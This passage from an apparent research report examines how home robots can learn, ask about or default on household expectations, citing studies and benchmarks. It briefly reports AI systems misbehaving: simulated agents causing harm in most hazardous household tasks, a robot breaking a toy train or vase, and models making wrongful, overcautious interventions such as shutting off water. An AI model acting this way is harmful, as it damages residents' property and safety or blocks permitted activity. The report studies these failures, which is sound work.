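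This would cover lamps, but it works less well for expectations specific to one household. A community has no rule about whether a vacuum may enter a particular painting room. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) applies the contract comparison to large language models and also starts from the premise that a complete contract is infeasible.

Two results from contract economics are useful to someone designing a home robot. One concerns jobs in which some outcomes are easier to measure than others. When schools pay teachers by test scores, teachers teach to the test, so a fixed salary may be better. Similarly, a robot can measure dirt easily but not annoyance. Suppose the engineer has guessed a cable penalty of only 60, when the true figure is well over 100. Plan A then scores 89 and wins. If the engineer halves the reward for clean floor, A scores 47.5 minus 6,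 or 41.5, and B scores 42.5, so the robot chooses the right plan despite the poor guess.

Economists also argue that when a contract leaves a decision open, control should go to the party whose decisions outside the contract most affect the joint result. In a home with a robot vacuum, that may well be the person who clears the floor. If so, that person should control the schedule, even if somebody else bought the robot and installed the app.

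### Learning from the state of a room

People have usually lived in a home long before a robot arrives, so the home shows some of what they care about. If a fragile vase still stands beside a busy path, somebody has probably been careful around it. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) presents an algorithm based on this observation.

The algorithm starts with a guess $\theta$ about what the resident cares about. It considers all the ways that a resident with those concerns could have behaved up to now, and adds up the probability of every past that ends in the room as the robot finds it, $s_0$:

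$$p(s_0 \mid \theta) = \sum_{\text{pasts ending in } s_0} p(\text{past} \mid \theta).$$

The robot then adjusts $\theta$ to make the observed room as probable as possible. Suppose a lamp has a 20% chance of surviving a year with a careless resident and a 90% chance with a careful one. Finding the lamp intact after a year multiplies the odds that the resident is careful rather than careless by 4.5. Finally, the robot adds what it has inferred to the objective somebody gave it.

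Shah and colleagues compared the algorithm with two side-effect penalties in small simulated rooms. All three avoided a vase in the robot's path. In a room with a moving toy train, the robot penalised for any deviation from the starting state immediately broke the train to keep it in one place. When the train needed a new battery, both penalties counted supplying one as an unwanted change, while the algorithm inferred that the resident wanted the train to run. The algorithm also learned to pick apples after observing a basket with two apples in it. It is doubtful that owners would want this, as Shah and colleagues acknowledge, because a robot might do a job it had inferred instead of the one it was given.

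The algorithm failed when the vase stood where the resident had no reason to walk. An intact vase was then no evidence that the resident had taken care to avoid it, so the robot broke it. With either penalty, the robot left the vase intact. Oddly, the algorithm did better when the robot didn't know where the resident had started, because it then considered possible histories in which the resident could have broken the vase.

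These rooms were grids of squares. The robot had an exact model of how everything in them worked, and the researchers had chosen the relevant features by hand. Lindner, Shah and colleagues relaxed some of these assumptions in *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (2021). They used learned models to simulate backwards in time, and reproduced a simulated robot's skill from a single state.

More recent work focuses on tidying. *Personalized Robotic Object Rearrangement from Scene Context* (2025) introduces a benchmark in which a robot sees a partly arranged home and must place more objects where that user would. In *Explaining Why Things Go Where They Go* (2025), Fashae, Burke and colleagues identify four reasons people keep things where they do: the object fits the space, it is within easy reach, it belongs with related objects, or people would expect to find it there. *Abstention-Aware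 Personalized Object Rearrangement via Uncertainty-Guided LLM Assistance* (2026) adds the decision not to place an object, which matters when papers that look messy are already arranged as the user wants.

### A room arranged for a robot

The field evidence suggests a problem with this idea, though the argument here is this report's own. The state of a home with a robot in it reflects what people put up with as well as what they like, and a robot that learns from that state confuses the two.

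Fink and colleagues describe a man in the Swiss study who lived alone and, before every run, put his coffee table on the sofa and moved the chairs away. A tidying robot that learned from his living room at that moment would infer that coffee tables belong on sofas. A robot vacuum is especially likely to make this mistake because it observes the room mainly while cleaning, so its own maps might never show the table on the floor. None of the four reasons Fashae and colleagues identify covers an object that somebody moved to let a robot past.

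The best reply is that the algorithm can model the robot's limits. Suppose the resident chooses an arrangement $s$ that maximises

$$u(s) + v(s, k),$$

where $u$ is how much he likes living with the arrangement and $v$ is how much he gains from a robot with abilities $k$ running in it. The numbers below are invented.

| Where the table is | $u$ | $v$ with the old robot | Total | $v$ with a better robot | Total |
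|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the floor | 5 | 0 | 5 | 8 | 13 |
| On the sofa | 0 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

With the old robot, he puts the table on the sofa. An algorithm that leaves out $v$ infers that he prefers the table there, when he actually prefers it on the floor. An algorithm that includes $v$ correctly infers only that he minds the table being on the sofa by less than 8. It also predicts that he will leave the table on the floor once he has a robot that can get around it.

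This reply rescues much of the original idea. The simplest inferences also still hold, because people don't keep a vase intact for the robot's sake. But the new robot would need to know what the old one couldn't do, which may be difficult if they come from different manufacturers. People's motives are also mixed. The mother in the Swiss study whose family covered the television cables had long been annoyed by them, so the change belongs partly to $u$ and partly to $v$, and a robot can't tell how much belongs to each from one look at the room.

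Two observations of the home can separate $u$ from $v$, at least roughly, if the robot's abilities or its presence changed between them. A few photographs taken before the robot arrives would show $u$ without $v$, and so would a view of the living room between runs. The field researchers' habit of visiting a week before delivery would therefore help the algorithm too. Permanent changes remain difficult. If somebody cuts the tassels off a rug before the robot arrives, the robot cannot detect that the rug ever had them.

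### Whose wishes count

The discussion so far has mostly treated the resident as one person. In a shared home, whoever controls the robot sets its objective, and the others live with the result. In 17 of the 20 shared Danish homes, one person was always responsible for the robot.

Most research on personalised robots assumes a single user with consistent preferences. *Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making* (2026) uses a dataset in which people often accepted different places for the same object. It combines them into one consistent user by taking the most frequent answer, such as the top cabinet for a pan, and marks as wrong the other places people had accepted. *COMMET* (2025), a system for handling conflicts that people cause during a robot's task, includes a second person who gives the robot orders, but it resolves the conflict by predicting what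 "the user" would prefer.

Suppose four people share the home with the cable. Three of them assign a penalty of 20 to dragging the cable, and the fourth, who owns the lamp, assigns 300. Plan B is worth 85 to everyone, while plan A is worth 93 to each of the three and 65 to the owner. The robot's choice depends on how it combines their wishes.

| Rule | Plan | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The person with the app decides (here, one of the three) | A | The others have no say |
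| The majority decides | A | Three slight preferences outweigh one strong one |
| Average the four costs (90) | A, by 86 to 85 | The owner can reverse it by claiming a cost of 400 |
| Choose the plan whose worst-off resident does best | B | One person's extreme wish can govern the home |
| Anybody can veto a risk | B | With enough residents, the robot can't do anything |
| The lamp's owner decides | B | Nobody owns the noise or the hallway |

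No single rule suits every household decision. It seems sensible to let people decide about their own rooms and belongings, to give everyone a veto over cameras and being woken up, and to average only milder wishes, such as how often to clean the hall. Vetoes make it harder to change a home even without a robot to enforce them. Fink and colleagues noticed that people living alone found it easier to adjust their homes, because in a shared home it took some effort to get everybody to agree to changes like putting a carpet away.

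Civit, Andriella and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-User Personalisation in Human-Robot Interaction*, combine reasons instead of votes. Every wish, reason and observation becomes an argument with a starting score between 0 and 1, and arguments support or attack one another. For each argument, the system subtracts the strength of its attackers from that of its supporters to get a number $E$. If $E$ is positive, a starting score $\tau$ becomes

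$$\tau + (1-\tau)\,\frac{E^2}{1+E^2},$$

and if $E$ is negative, the score falls in a similar way. Say that "vacuum now" starts at 0.5. "Guests are coming" supports it with 0.8, and "the baby may wake up" attacks it with 0.3. Then $E$ is 0.5 and the score rises to 0.6. If the baby's argument had the 0.8 and the guests' the 0.3, the score would fall to 0.4.

Residents can see why the robot acted as it did, and the result changes with circumstances, such as when the baby wakes up. Civit and colleagues demonstrated the system on a case in which a caregiver and the person in their care want different things during a frailty assessment. They also found that the starting scores affect the outcome. Somebody has to set those scores, and if the person with the app does it, the household has the same problem as before, even though residents can see the robot's reasons.

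### What to leave off the list

A written list of expectations will always miss some, and long lists can be harder to follow. The language models followed each requirement less reliably when they had 19 at once. The alternative is to leave some expectations to the common sense that large models have learned from text and pictures. This already includes facts such as that lamps break and babies sleep, so nobody has to think of specifying them.

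AI agents may recognise a hazard, though, and still not act on it. *Look Before You Jump In* (2026) tested agents controlling a robot by giving them household instructions that would cause harm. When a task would put a closed medicine bottle or cleaning product next to food or within reach of a baby or a kitten, the agents refused in 6.7% of runs, mentioned the danger in 7.8% and caused harm in 61.1%. Yet agents often recognised such hazards when asked to judge them. Having them write out their reasoning first made almost no difference, but a reminder about hazards helped. A short written list may therefore be useful even when the model already knows everything on it.

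Models can also overprotect people. In the simulated homes of *HomeLoop* (2026), wrongful interventions generally outnumbered missed ones. The highest-scoring model, Astra, shut off the water after photographing a tipped-over can. More caution about intervening isn't a complete answer, since another model, Gemma, often failed to act when it should have. Gemma also succeeded only 42% of the time in ten additional homes, compared with 60% for the same mix of tasks in the main home.

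A robot with common sense also needs physical skill. In *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a robot rearranging a room tips over a bedside cabinet, and the lamp on it falls into a gap between the furniture and stays there. The robot needed a steadier arm, which no objective, written or learned, would have given it.

*RobotValues* (Han, Kim and Jo, 2026) is the clearest guide to which expectations still need to be written down. It tested ten vision-language models, mostly small ones used in robotics, on 8,707 computer-generated household scenes in which several reasonable actions served different values. In one, water has spilled in a hallway where a woman is crying, and the robot can mop the floor or comfort her. By default, the models favoured safety and fitting in with people's routines, and tended to neglect privacy.

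Han and colleagues told the models to prioritize a particular value. When that value conflicted with what a model would otherwise have done, the models chose correctly only 13% to 25% of the time, while random guessing would have scored about 20%. Training one of the small models on such cases raised its score from 18% to 78%, so the weakness can be reduced, and it may be less severe in larger models.

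For now, an engineer can handle the lamp by giving the model a reminder, since the model's default behavior probably matches what the owner wants. But on privacy, models' default behavior conflicts with what many owners want, and an instruction may not change it. A rule about who sees the pictures is therefore safer as a hard limit in the camera's control software, where the model can't weigh it against other goals.

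## Choosing whether the robot should ask, infer or follow a default

A robot that doesn't know whether its user minds something can ask, guess from what it has already learned, or follow its maker's default. The home studies suggest that owners would soon tire of being asked, even if asking seems safest. Most of the Danish owners interviewed by Schneiders and colleagues wanted their robots out of sight and earshot, and questions would interrupt people who bought a robot so that they could stop thinking about the floor. Most of the British households hardly opened the app, so offering the choice in a menu there would usually leave the default in place.

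### What a question costs

Suppose a robot vacuum reaches some stacks of paper under a desk, and there is a 20% chance that the user minds it cleaning there. If the user does mind and the robot goes ahead, putting the papers back in order takes 10 minutes. If the robot stays away needlessly, the user spends 1.5 minutes cleaning the spot by hand. Answering a question takes half a minute. With $p$ as the chance that the user minds, the expected costs in minutes are

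$$\text{act} = 10p = 2.0, \qquad \text{avoid} = 1.5(1-p) = 1.2, \qquad \text{ask} = 0.5.$$

The robot should ask, assuming somebody is there and gives the right answer. With these numbers, asking is best whenever $p$ is between 5% and 67%. Below that range the robot should go ahead, and above it, stay away. If nobody is home, the robot should go ahead only if $p$ is below 13%, so here it should leave the papers alone. People seem to decide whether to ask in a similar way, and *Act or Clarify?* (2026) models when they ask for clarification in terms of expected regret.

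Ten such questions in one run take 5 minutes to answer, less than the 12 minutes lost by avoiding all ten spots or the 20 lost by cleaning them all regardless. But a household that runs the robot five times a week would spend 25 minutes answering questions, and the British households saved only about 24 minutes of cleaning a week. The robot could always choose the option that wastes the least time and still not be worth having. These figures don't include annoyance, which is probably greater by the tenth question than at the first.

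If the robot remembers the answers and they stay valid, the questions take the household 5 minutes in total, compared with 250 minutes over 50 runs if the robot asks again each time. An answer that holds for $n$ runs takes only $0.5/n$ minutes per run, so asking is worthwhile even when an objection is much less likely. With $n = 10$, the robot should ask whenever the chance that the user minds is between 0.5% and about 97%. A robot that remembers answers should therefore ask about nearly everything once, and most of those questions would come in the first few days, when owners know least about living with it.

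Answers also go out of date, for instance when somebody files the papers. If each of the ten answers lasts ten runs on average, the robot has to ask roughly one new question per run, or 2.5 minutes a week. That seems tolerable if the robot can detect which answer has expired.

*PACT* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested asking and remembering over several simulated days. A robot helped ten simulated people in five virtual homes, once an hour from 9 a.m. to 9 p.m. Before helping, it could ask what the person was trying to do or which task they needed done. Robots that could ask generally did better than robots that only guessed. The better ones often relied more on memory as it filled up, but that memory was less reliable when the person or the home changed from one day to the next. Other versions did well mainly by asking a lot.

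He et al. penalise questions by dividing a robot's accuracy by one plus the number of questions it asks per step. A robot that helps correctly 90% of the time but asks one question in each hourly step scores 0.45, while a robot that never asks and is right half the time scores 0.5. That penalty seems harsh for one question, but perhaps not for twelve a day.

### When the robot misjudges its own certainty

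These calculations depend on the robot's estimate of $p$, the chance that the user minds. If the robot estimates 2% when the true figure is 20%, it goes ahead without asking, because it calculates that the user will lose only 0.2 minutes on average. The true expected loss is 2.0 minutes, four times the loss from asking.

Current models can be very poor at judging their own certainty. Pathak and Krishna (2026), in *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?*, made a simulated arm fail from known causes, then had six open vision-language models diagnose the failures. A model could act on its own diagnosis or ask a scripted stand-in for a person, who gave the right cause 80% of the time, an unhelpful reply 15% of the time and a wrong cause 5% of the time. A correct repair carried a penalty of 1, a wrong one added 10, and a question added 3. Under this scoring, a robot that is right 40% of the time should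 ask, because the expected penalty is 5.4 for asking and 7.0 for acting. A robot that is right 80% of the time should act, with an expected penalty of 3.0 instead of 4.8. The two options are equal at 59% accuracy, or at 24% if the penalty for a question doubles.

The models didn't follow this logic. They asked about as often when the penalty for asking was four times as high, and their stated confidence didn't predict whether they were right. In three of the six combinations of model and failure type that Pathak and Krishna checked, moving the option "cannot be determined" from the bottom of the list to the top cut refusals from at least 78% to at most 6%. These were fairly small models, and larger ones may do better. Even so, it makes sense to base any robot's decision to ask on how often the robot has been right in tests rather than on its stated confidence.

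The same experiment shows that a robot should check its own sensors before it interrupts anyone. Force sensors identified the cause of a dropped object in 99% of cases, while no method using camera images got above 55%. When the models received the force readings as ten lines of text, four of the six began to do better than always guessing the most common cause.

In *CATWAY* (Derner, 2026), the language model only helps estimate whether an instruction is clear, ambiguous, impossible or unsafe. A fixed table of penalties then determines whether the robot acts, asks or refuses. The penalty is 20 for carrying out an unsafe instruction and 1 for asking about a clear one. If the only doubt is whether an instruction is clear or unsafe, the robot acts when it is at least 95% sure the instruction is clear. The threshold falls to 83% if the only doubt is whether the instruction is clear or ambiguous.

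On written household instructions, the system's average penalty was 0.28, compared with 0.57 to 0.83 for simpler methods, and it carried out none of the 142 unsafe instructions in the tests. It needs eleven answers from the model for each decision. Derner chose the penalties, but a household that dislikes being asked questions could change them without any retraining.

### Choosing between acting, asking and learning

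A robot may also understand an instruction but be unable to carry it out, in which case asking what the user wants doesn't help. In *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) try to distinguish this case from those where asking would help. Their robot arm generates ten possible movements. A learned model predicts the outcome of each, and a vision-language model describes the outcomes in words, such as "the robot inserts the block into the back right hole". The list of outcomes also includes "none of the above".

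The vision-language model then guesses what the user might have meant and how likely each meaning is. Suppose somebody asks for the block to go in the hole on the side of their dominant hand, and all ten movements end at the right-hand hole. A careless model would pick one of them. If the model first allows a 10% chance that the user is left-handed, then

$$P(\text{none of the above}) = 0.9 \times 0 + 0.1 \times 1 = 0.1,$$

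and the possibility stays open.

Finally, the system keeps every option whose probability exceeds a cut-off. Yuan and colleagues used 80 practice cases to set this cut-off so that the remaining options should include all the right ones at least 85% of the time. If one movement remains, the robot carries it out. If several options remain, it asks. If only "none of the above" remains, it asks a person to take over the arm and learns from the correction.

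They tested this in simulation and on a laboratory arm. In one task, the arm received 20 clear and 20 ambiguous instructions for putting a cup into one of two bins. The table gives the results for the ambiguous instructions.

| Version | Succeeded | Acted and failed |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the likeliest movement | 10 of 20 | 8 of 20 |
| Can also ask | 13 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| Can also ask, after learning from corrections | 16 of 20 | 4 of 20 |

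Asking reduced failures more than it increased successes, because in five trials the robot rightly asked for help with something it couldn't do. With 20 trials per version, a difference of three successes could easily be due to chance. The 85% guarantee also applies only to situations like the practice cases, so it no longer holds once someone buys a third bin.

Yuan and colleagues count a question as one step of human effort, the same as briefly steering the robot's arm. The study by He and colleagues gives a question as much weight as a whole opportunity to help. The first assumption favours a robot that asks often, while the second favours one that seldom asks. Neither weighting is based on observing people answer questions at home.

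### Learning from a few answers

A robot can ask fewer questions if each answer covers many situations. *TidyBot* (2023), an early example of inferring rules from a few cases, used a language model to generalize from a handful of one person's choices. A real robot following such rules tidied test scenes with an 85% success rate.

Once the robot in the study by Merker and colleagues has worked out what its teacher neglected, it shows the user two movements that differ in that respect, such as two paths for the coffee mug, one of which passes closer to a person. It explains what it is unsure about and asks which movement is better. People sometimes answer carelessly, so it treats the answer as evidence instead of proof. In simplified form, if $R$ is the score that the robot's current estimate of the objective gives to each path, it assumes

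$$P(\text{user picks } A) = \frac{e^{R(A)}}{e^{R(A)} + e^{R(B)}}.$$

If path A scores one point higher than path B, the robot assigns a 73% probability to the user picking A, so one surprising answer shifts its estimate without overturning it. It then chooses the next pair of paths based on how much information it expects the answer to provide.

The 30.8% improvement mentioned earlier was the largest in any simulated set-up. The average advantage over the standard method across all set-ups was 13.0% after five questions and 11.3% after ten. Merker and colleagues also had 12 people answer 80 questions each, under four conditions. Targeting the questions helped the robot recover the right objective, and so did explaining them. The explanations also made answering feel like less work. But one participant wasn't sure how much weight to give the feature the robot had named, and another preferred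 to balance the features without help.

The researchers had told participants to want the mug kept upright, near the table, and away from the laptop and the person. The experiment shows that targeted questions can recover wishes people already have in mind, but not that they bring out new ones. Participants watched the movements in simulation because some would have been unsafe on a real arm. A vacuum owner would presumably have to compare two clips on a phone, which could take longer than half a minute.

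CLIPR, the method in *Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making*, starts with a short interview. A language model reads about ten sample requests, each with several acceptable responses, and looks for choices the user hasn't settled, such as whether drinks should be hot or cold. It asks about one of these at a time until it judges the answers sufficient, then writes them as rules, such as "Always serve drinks cold". The robot follows these rules without asking again unless it starts making more mistakes than usual. It may then ask another question and revise a rule, but it keeps the revision only if the new rules do at least as well as the old ones on decisions the user has already judged.

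In the first tests, another language model played the user and answered from a fixed list of preferences. The figures show how often each method's choice matched those preferences.

| Written test | CLIPR | Best rival | No information about the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous kitchen requests | 83.3% | 82.8% | 50.3% |
| Where to put stray objects | 47.8% | 44.4% | 28.0% |
| Which item to fetch | 67.1% | 60.3% | 30.8% |

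In the second test, even the best method chose the wrong place more than half the time. Ten questions are probably too few to learn where a whole household's belongings go.

Thirty people aged 18 to 30 then answered up to five questions and tried CLIPR on written scenarios, mostly set in a kitchen. In situations like those in its examples, CLIPR chose correctly 84.0% of the time, compared with 69.5% for a method that kept the interview as a transcript instead of turning it into rules. In less familiar situations the difference was two percentage points, which could be due to chance. All but one participant agreed that the rules represented their preferences.

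CLIPR assumes that preferences stay the same and that the user accepts or corrects every action afterwards. The second assumption would be hard to meet in a home. For example, someone who goes out while the robot cleans won't give it feedback. Without feedback, the robot can't detect that its mistakes have become more frequent, so it could keep following a wrong rule for as long as it is in use.

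*COMMET* applies a similar idea to situations where other people get in the robot's way. Before using the robot, its owner chooses one of four responses to each of 20 sample conflicts and rates how urgent each situation is. The samples cover four types of conflict, with five of each. For example, if someone is washing their hands at the sink where the robot should put an apple, the robot could wait, speak to the person, find another place, or tell the user and await instructions. When the robot later detects a real conflict, a language model summarises the owner's five answers for that type and picks a response. This one-time setup would take 10 minutes at half a minute per answer.

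The system classified 87.26% of test cases correctly, compared with 73.58% for GPT-4o, an older general-purpose model. But many of those cases contained no conflict, and its accuracy on those that did was only 77.17%. The paper doesn't report how accurately the system predicted preferences, so it's unclear whether 20 answers are enough. People may also be more patient with a stranger in an imagined scenario than with a family member who often keeps them waiting for the bathroom.

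### Choosing the moment to ask

*EgoAsk* (Hu, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of teaching a robot about somebody's belongings, such as which mug is theirs. Eighteen people wearing smart glasses tidied objects in a simulated home. They either decided what to teach the robot, answered its questions while tidying, or answered its questions afterwards.

Overall workload didn't differ significantly, but the kind of effort did. When the robot asked the questions, people found it easier to keep track of what it still needed to know. When it asked during the task, they didn't need to recall as much of what they had been doing, because the object was in front of them. Eleven of the 18 participants ranked being asked during the task first, though some said the questions interrupted them, and others preferred to wait until they had finished. All of them were already handling the objects,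 unlike an owner who gets a question about a mug while at work.

A robot can at least space out its questions. In *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025), the robot asks a question when its uncertainty about the person's goal exceeds a threshold. This threshold reflects the burden of interrupting the person, so it is high just after a question and falls steadily to a minimum. The robot measures its uncertainty by entropy, which is highest when all possible goals are equally likely.

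This rule would prevent ten questions in a row, but it ignores how serious a mistake would be. A vacuum that is equally likely to start on the left or the right has an entropy of 1 bit, while one that estimates a 5% chance of ruining somebody's papers has an entropy of 0.29 bits. If it used entropy alone, it would ask which side to start on but drive into the papers without asking. A home robot would need to space out its questions and also consider consequences like those at the start of this section.

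People also differ in how much they want to hear from a robot. *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* (2026) treats the frequency of notifications as a preference to learn, along with the robot's speed and how close it comes. Ten adults with severe physical impairments took part in the study, which used a simulated kitchen. A robot that learned a user's notification preference first could better judge whether each later question was worth the interruption.

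### Who a default leaves out

A default requires no time from the user, and it suits expectations that nearly everyone shares, such as that a vacuum shouldn't start at three in the morning. For a new owner, the maker's best estimate of $p$ is the share of households that mind. If only 4% of households mind the robot cleaning under desks, going ahead loses the user 0.4 minutes on average, slightly less than asking.

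That average combines 96 homes in a hundred that lose nothing with four that lose 10 minutes every time. If all of the roughly 24 million robot vacuums shipped in 2025 had this default, the default would be wrong for nearly a million homes. Those owners could change the setting, but the British trial suggests that many never would.

Learning from more people doesn't fully solve this. *After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (2026) trained an assistant on conversations with many invented users. In a test, 34 real people preferred its personalised responses in 62% of comparisons. The researchers concluded that a population can show which things people differ about, but not what a particular person prefers. A robot maker could use the population to decide what to ask and let the owner answer. *StARS* (2026) is designed to reduce the number of answers needed by using patterns that a person shares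 with other users.

Even one person's wishes can be hard to turn into a default. In *Older Adults' Task Preferences for Robot Assistance in the Home* (2023), a robot vacuum owner who had to clear the floor before each run didn't want a robot "deciding, 'Oh, I'm gonna run now.'" She also didn't want it running while the children were there, because it bumped into them. But she thought it might be all right for the robot to start by itself if the children had tracked in a lot of dirt, and they would probably still be around then. Never starting unasked would be the best default for her until the robot could tell when the children had left.

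### Matching the choice to the expectation

The robot should ask when it might cause harm that is hard to undo. If the papers under the desk were irreplaceable and losing them were as bad as losing 500 minutes, going ahead without asking would make sense only if the chance that the user minded was below one in a thousand. But the robot must be able to wait safely for the answer. If somebody's hair is caught in a vacuum's brush, the vacuum should stop before asking. If nobody replies to a question, the robot should take the option that is easier to reverse and mention it in the message at the end of the run. Otherwise, it may sit idle until the owner comes home from work.

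Inferring suits choices that come up often and are easy to correct, such as which cupboard the mugs go in. The robot sees many examples, and a mug in the wrong cupboard does little harm. But a confident wrong guess can go undetected. If the owner moves the mug every evening without telling the robot, the robot may count each delivery as a success.

A single household will probably need all three approaches. A vacuum could stay out of bedrooms at night by default, infer from its own records which rooms get dirty fastest, and ask only about papers on the floor.

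### Which methods researchers tried in homes

Most of this evidence comes from simulations, written scenarios and laboratories.

| Work | Test setting | People who took part |
|---|---|---|
| Merker and colleagues | Simulated arm, plus a demonstration on a real one | 12 |
| *Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making* | Written scenarios | 30 |
| Yuan and colleagues | Simulation and a laboratory arm | No user study |
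| *COMMET* | Staged scenes in seven indoor settings | No user results |
| He and colleagues | Virtual homes | Simulated people only |
| Pathak and Krishna | Simulated arm | Scripted answers only |
| Derner | Written instructions | No user study |
| Hu and colleagues | Simulated home | 18 |
| Xu and colleagues | Families' own homes, for about four days | 8 families |

Some studies fall between lab studies and studies in people's own homes. In *Longitudinal Robot Learning from Demonstration with Care Providers in a Home Environment* (2026), care providers taught a pair of robot arms during up to three visits to the Georgia Tech Aware Home, a house used for research. The rooms were realistic, but the participants didn't live there, so they didn't have to sleep, cook or look for things around the robot.

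Only one robot in the table worked in lived-in homes, and it did little asking or inferring of this kind. It followed a plan that Xu and colleagues had agreed with each family, in effect one long interview followed by a default made for that family. Most of those families strayed from their schedule within days, so a robot that remembers answers may need to check them much sooner than after the ten runs assumed above.

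## Testing a robot against expectations nobody stated

A maker can easily measure how much dust a home robot picks up, how much floor it covers and how much electricity it uses before selling it, but households tend to complain about other things. More than a decade ago, Vaussard, Fink and colleagues, in *Lessons Learned from Robotic Vacuum Cleaners Entering in the Home Ecosystem*, compared such measurements with household complaints. They tested seven robot vacuums in a laboratory while the nine Swiss households lived with their Roombas.

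An overhead camera tracked each robot around a two-room arena of 15.5 square metres. For the cleaning test, the researchers spread 15 grams of flour, sand and wood shavings over a square metre and weighed what the robot collected. Most robots picked up about 90% of the mixture from concrete, but none reached 35% on carpet. Even the slowest robot with a map finished the arena about three times as fast as those that moved at random.

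| What the laboratory measured | What households minded |
|---|---|
| Share of the floor covered | Missed spots in the middle of a room, and a route that made no sense |
| Dust collected from one type of floor | Dirt that the robot dropped again on reaching a carpet |
| Energy used per square metre | A charging station that had to stay plugged in |
| Bumps per hour against a weighted bin | Leaving the robot alone with fragile things |

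All nine households brought up the robot's electricity use without being asked. Vaussard and colleagues estimated that a robot used about a fifteenth of the energy needed to clean the same rooms with an ordinary vacuum. Most households still unplugged the charging station between runs, which stopped the robot from starting on schedule. A laboratory could measure the station's idle power, but researchers had to visit homes to learn that people would unplug it.

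Eight households called the robot's route stupid or impossible to understand, and six didn't want it to clean while they were out. Vaussard and colleagues expected robots with maps to be more acceptable, but they didn't put any in the homes. They acknowledge that nothing in their arena moved, so they hadn't tested how well the robots would cope with a real household.

### What standard tests and reviewers measure

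The current international test method is *Surface cleaning appliances* (2020, amended 2022), published by the IEC, which sets standards for electrical goods. Laboratories use it to measure how well a robot removes dust, larger debris and fibres, how much of a furnished test room it covers, how much noise it makes and how much energy it uses. They also measure the narrowest gap, the lowest overhang and the highest threshold it can pass. The last three measurements would have been useful to the Danish owners who raised a couch and removed door sills.

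The standard sets no pass mark and doesn't deal with safety. Its introduction lists four things the committee discussed but left out: picking up dust in corners, docking, not falling off edges, and blowing dust back into the room. Docking matters a great deal at home, as it did for the families whose reminder robots ran out of charge. A second edition is in progress, and ISS's *IEC/ASTM 62885-7 ED2*, a project page from Serbia's standards institute, shows that the draft moved to its next stage in May 2026.

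Product reviewers now use tests that more closely resemble real accidents. Lanctot's *Our Robot Vacuum Tests* describes an obstacle course at the review site RTINGS.com with shoes, socks, two kinds of cord, a pet bowl and two piles of fake pet waste. Testers record whether the robot avoids each object and whether they have to intervene, and they score the worst of three runs. Any contact with the waste counts as an intervention.

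The scoring is more forgiving than the course. Suppose that a robot drives through both piles of waste but avoids everything else. It has then avoided four of the five objects on the bare floor and three of the four on the carpet. The bare floor carries 56% of the score, the carpet 40%, and a bonus for always avoiding pet waste 4%. If the score is proportional to these rates, the robot gets

$$0.56 \times 80 + 0.40 \times 75 + 0.04 \times 0 = 74.8$$

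out of 100. Few owners would give it 75 after cleaning the carpet. A test can treat this expectation as a hard limit by reporting a failure separately, whatever the average is.

Reviewers also have to decide what to do when two expectations conflict. Techwalla's *How Robot Vacuums Are Tested* describes a CNET test course with six hazards. Seven models avoided none of them. One pile of fake waste is in a corner, so a robot can avoid it only by leaving the corner dirty.

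### Three benchmarks from 2026

A robot that takes spoken instructions needs broader tests than an obstacle course. The closest existing test is Sirdeshmukh and Wetter's benchmark, which uses an AI agent on a simulated iPhone instead of a robot. In one task, the user asks the agent to connect a colleague's AirPods so that two people can listen to a podcast with one earbud each. To pass, the agent must also switch to mono sound, centre the balance and keep the podcast playing. The user doesn't mention these requirements, but the agent can check the current settings.

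A language model drafted the scenarios from a list of 303 phone actions and a set of invented personas, and made each scenario harder until another model failed it. One of the researchers then revised the draft, and two experts checked that users would generally share the expectation. The final set has 205 scenarios, and an agent passes a scenario only if it meets every requirement.

| Model | Scenarios passed | Model | Scenarios passed |
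|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-pro | 48.3% | DeepSeek R1 | 22.4% |
| GPT-5 | 44.9% | GPT-5.1 | 20.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 39.5% | GPT-4.1 | 18.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 38.5% | Llama 4 Maverick | 18.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.7% | GPT-OSS-120B | 16.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 30.2% | Llama 4 Scout | 11.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 28.3% | GPT-OSS-20B | 9.8% |
| DeepSeek V3p1 | 27.3% | Gemma 3n E4B | 4.9% |

The researchers kept only scenarios that at least one leading model had failed, so these figures don't show how often the models miss what users expect. They are more useful for comparing models, and newer models may well do better. When agents met only some of the requirements, it was often because they had acted without first checking things like the calendar. The agents also couldn't ask the user questions, so the test gave no credit to an agent that would sensibly have asked.

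*LIBERO-PeRM* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a simulated robot arm honours a preference while doing a task. It covers 37 preferences: eight about movement, such as keeping away from the stove; 14 about handling, such as picking up a mug by its handle; and 15 about what to choose, such as canned food. The benchmark has 312 tasks, some of which include no preference, for comparison. The table shows how six models did when the instruction explicitly stated the preference. Each pair of figures gives the share of tasks completed, then the score for honouring the preference.

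| Model | No preference | Movement | Handling | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 98% | 98% / 24% | 100% / 25% | 19% / 19% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 91% | 70% / 7% | 64% / 3% | 4% / 4% |
| GR00T-N1.6 | 88% | 90% / 21% | 77% / 12% | 10% / 10% |
| π0-fast | 87% | 80% / 28% | 73% / 18% | 18% / 18% |
| UniVLA | 81% | 90% / 10% | 72% / 4% | 0% / 0% |
| SmolVLA | 60% | 17% / 4% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |

The simplest explanation for π0.5's 25% is that every completed run got the second-lowest grade, so the figure probably doesn't mean that it handled objects correctly one time in four. Each completed run gets a grade of 0, ¼, ¾ or 1, and the model's score is exactly a quarter of its completion rate for both movement and handling. If so, the arm put the mug where it belonged but largely failed to hold it the way the user wanted.

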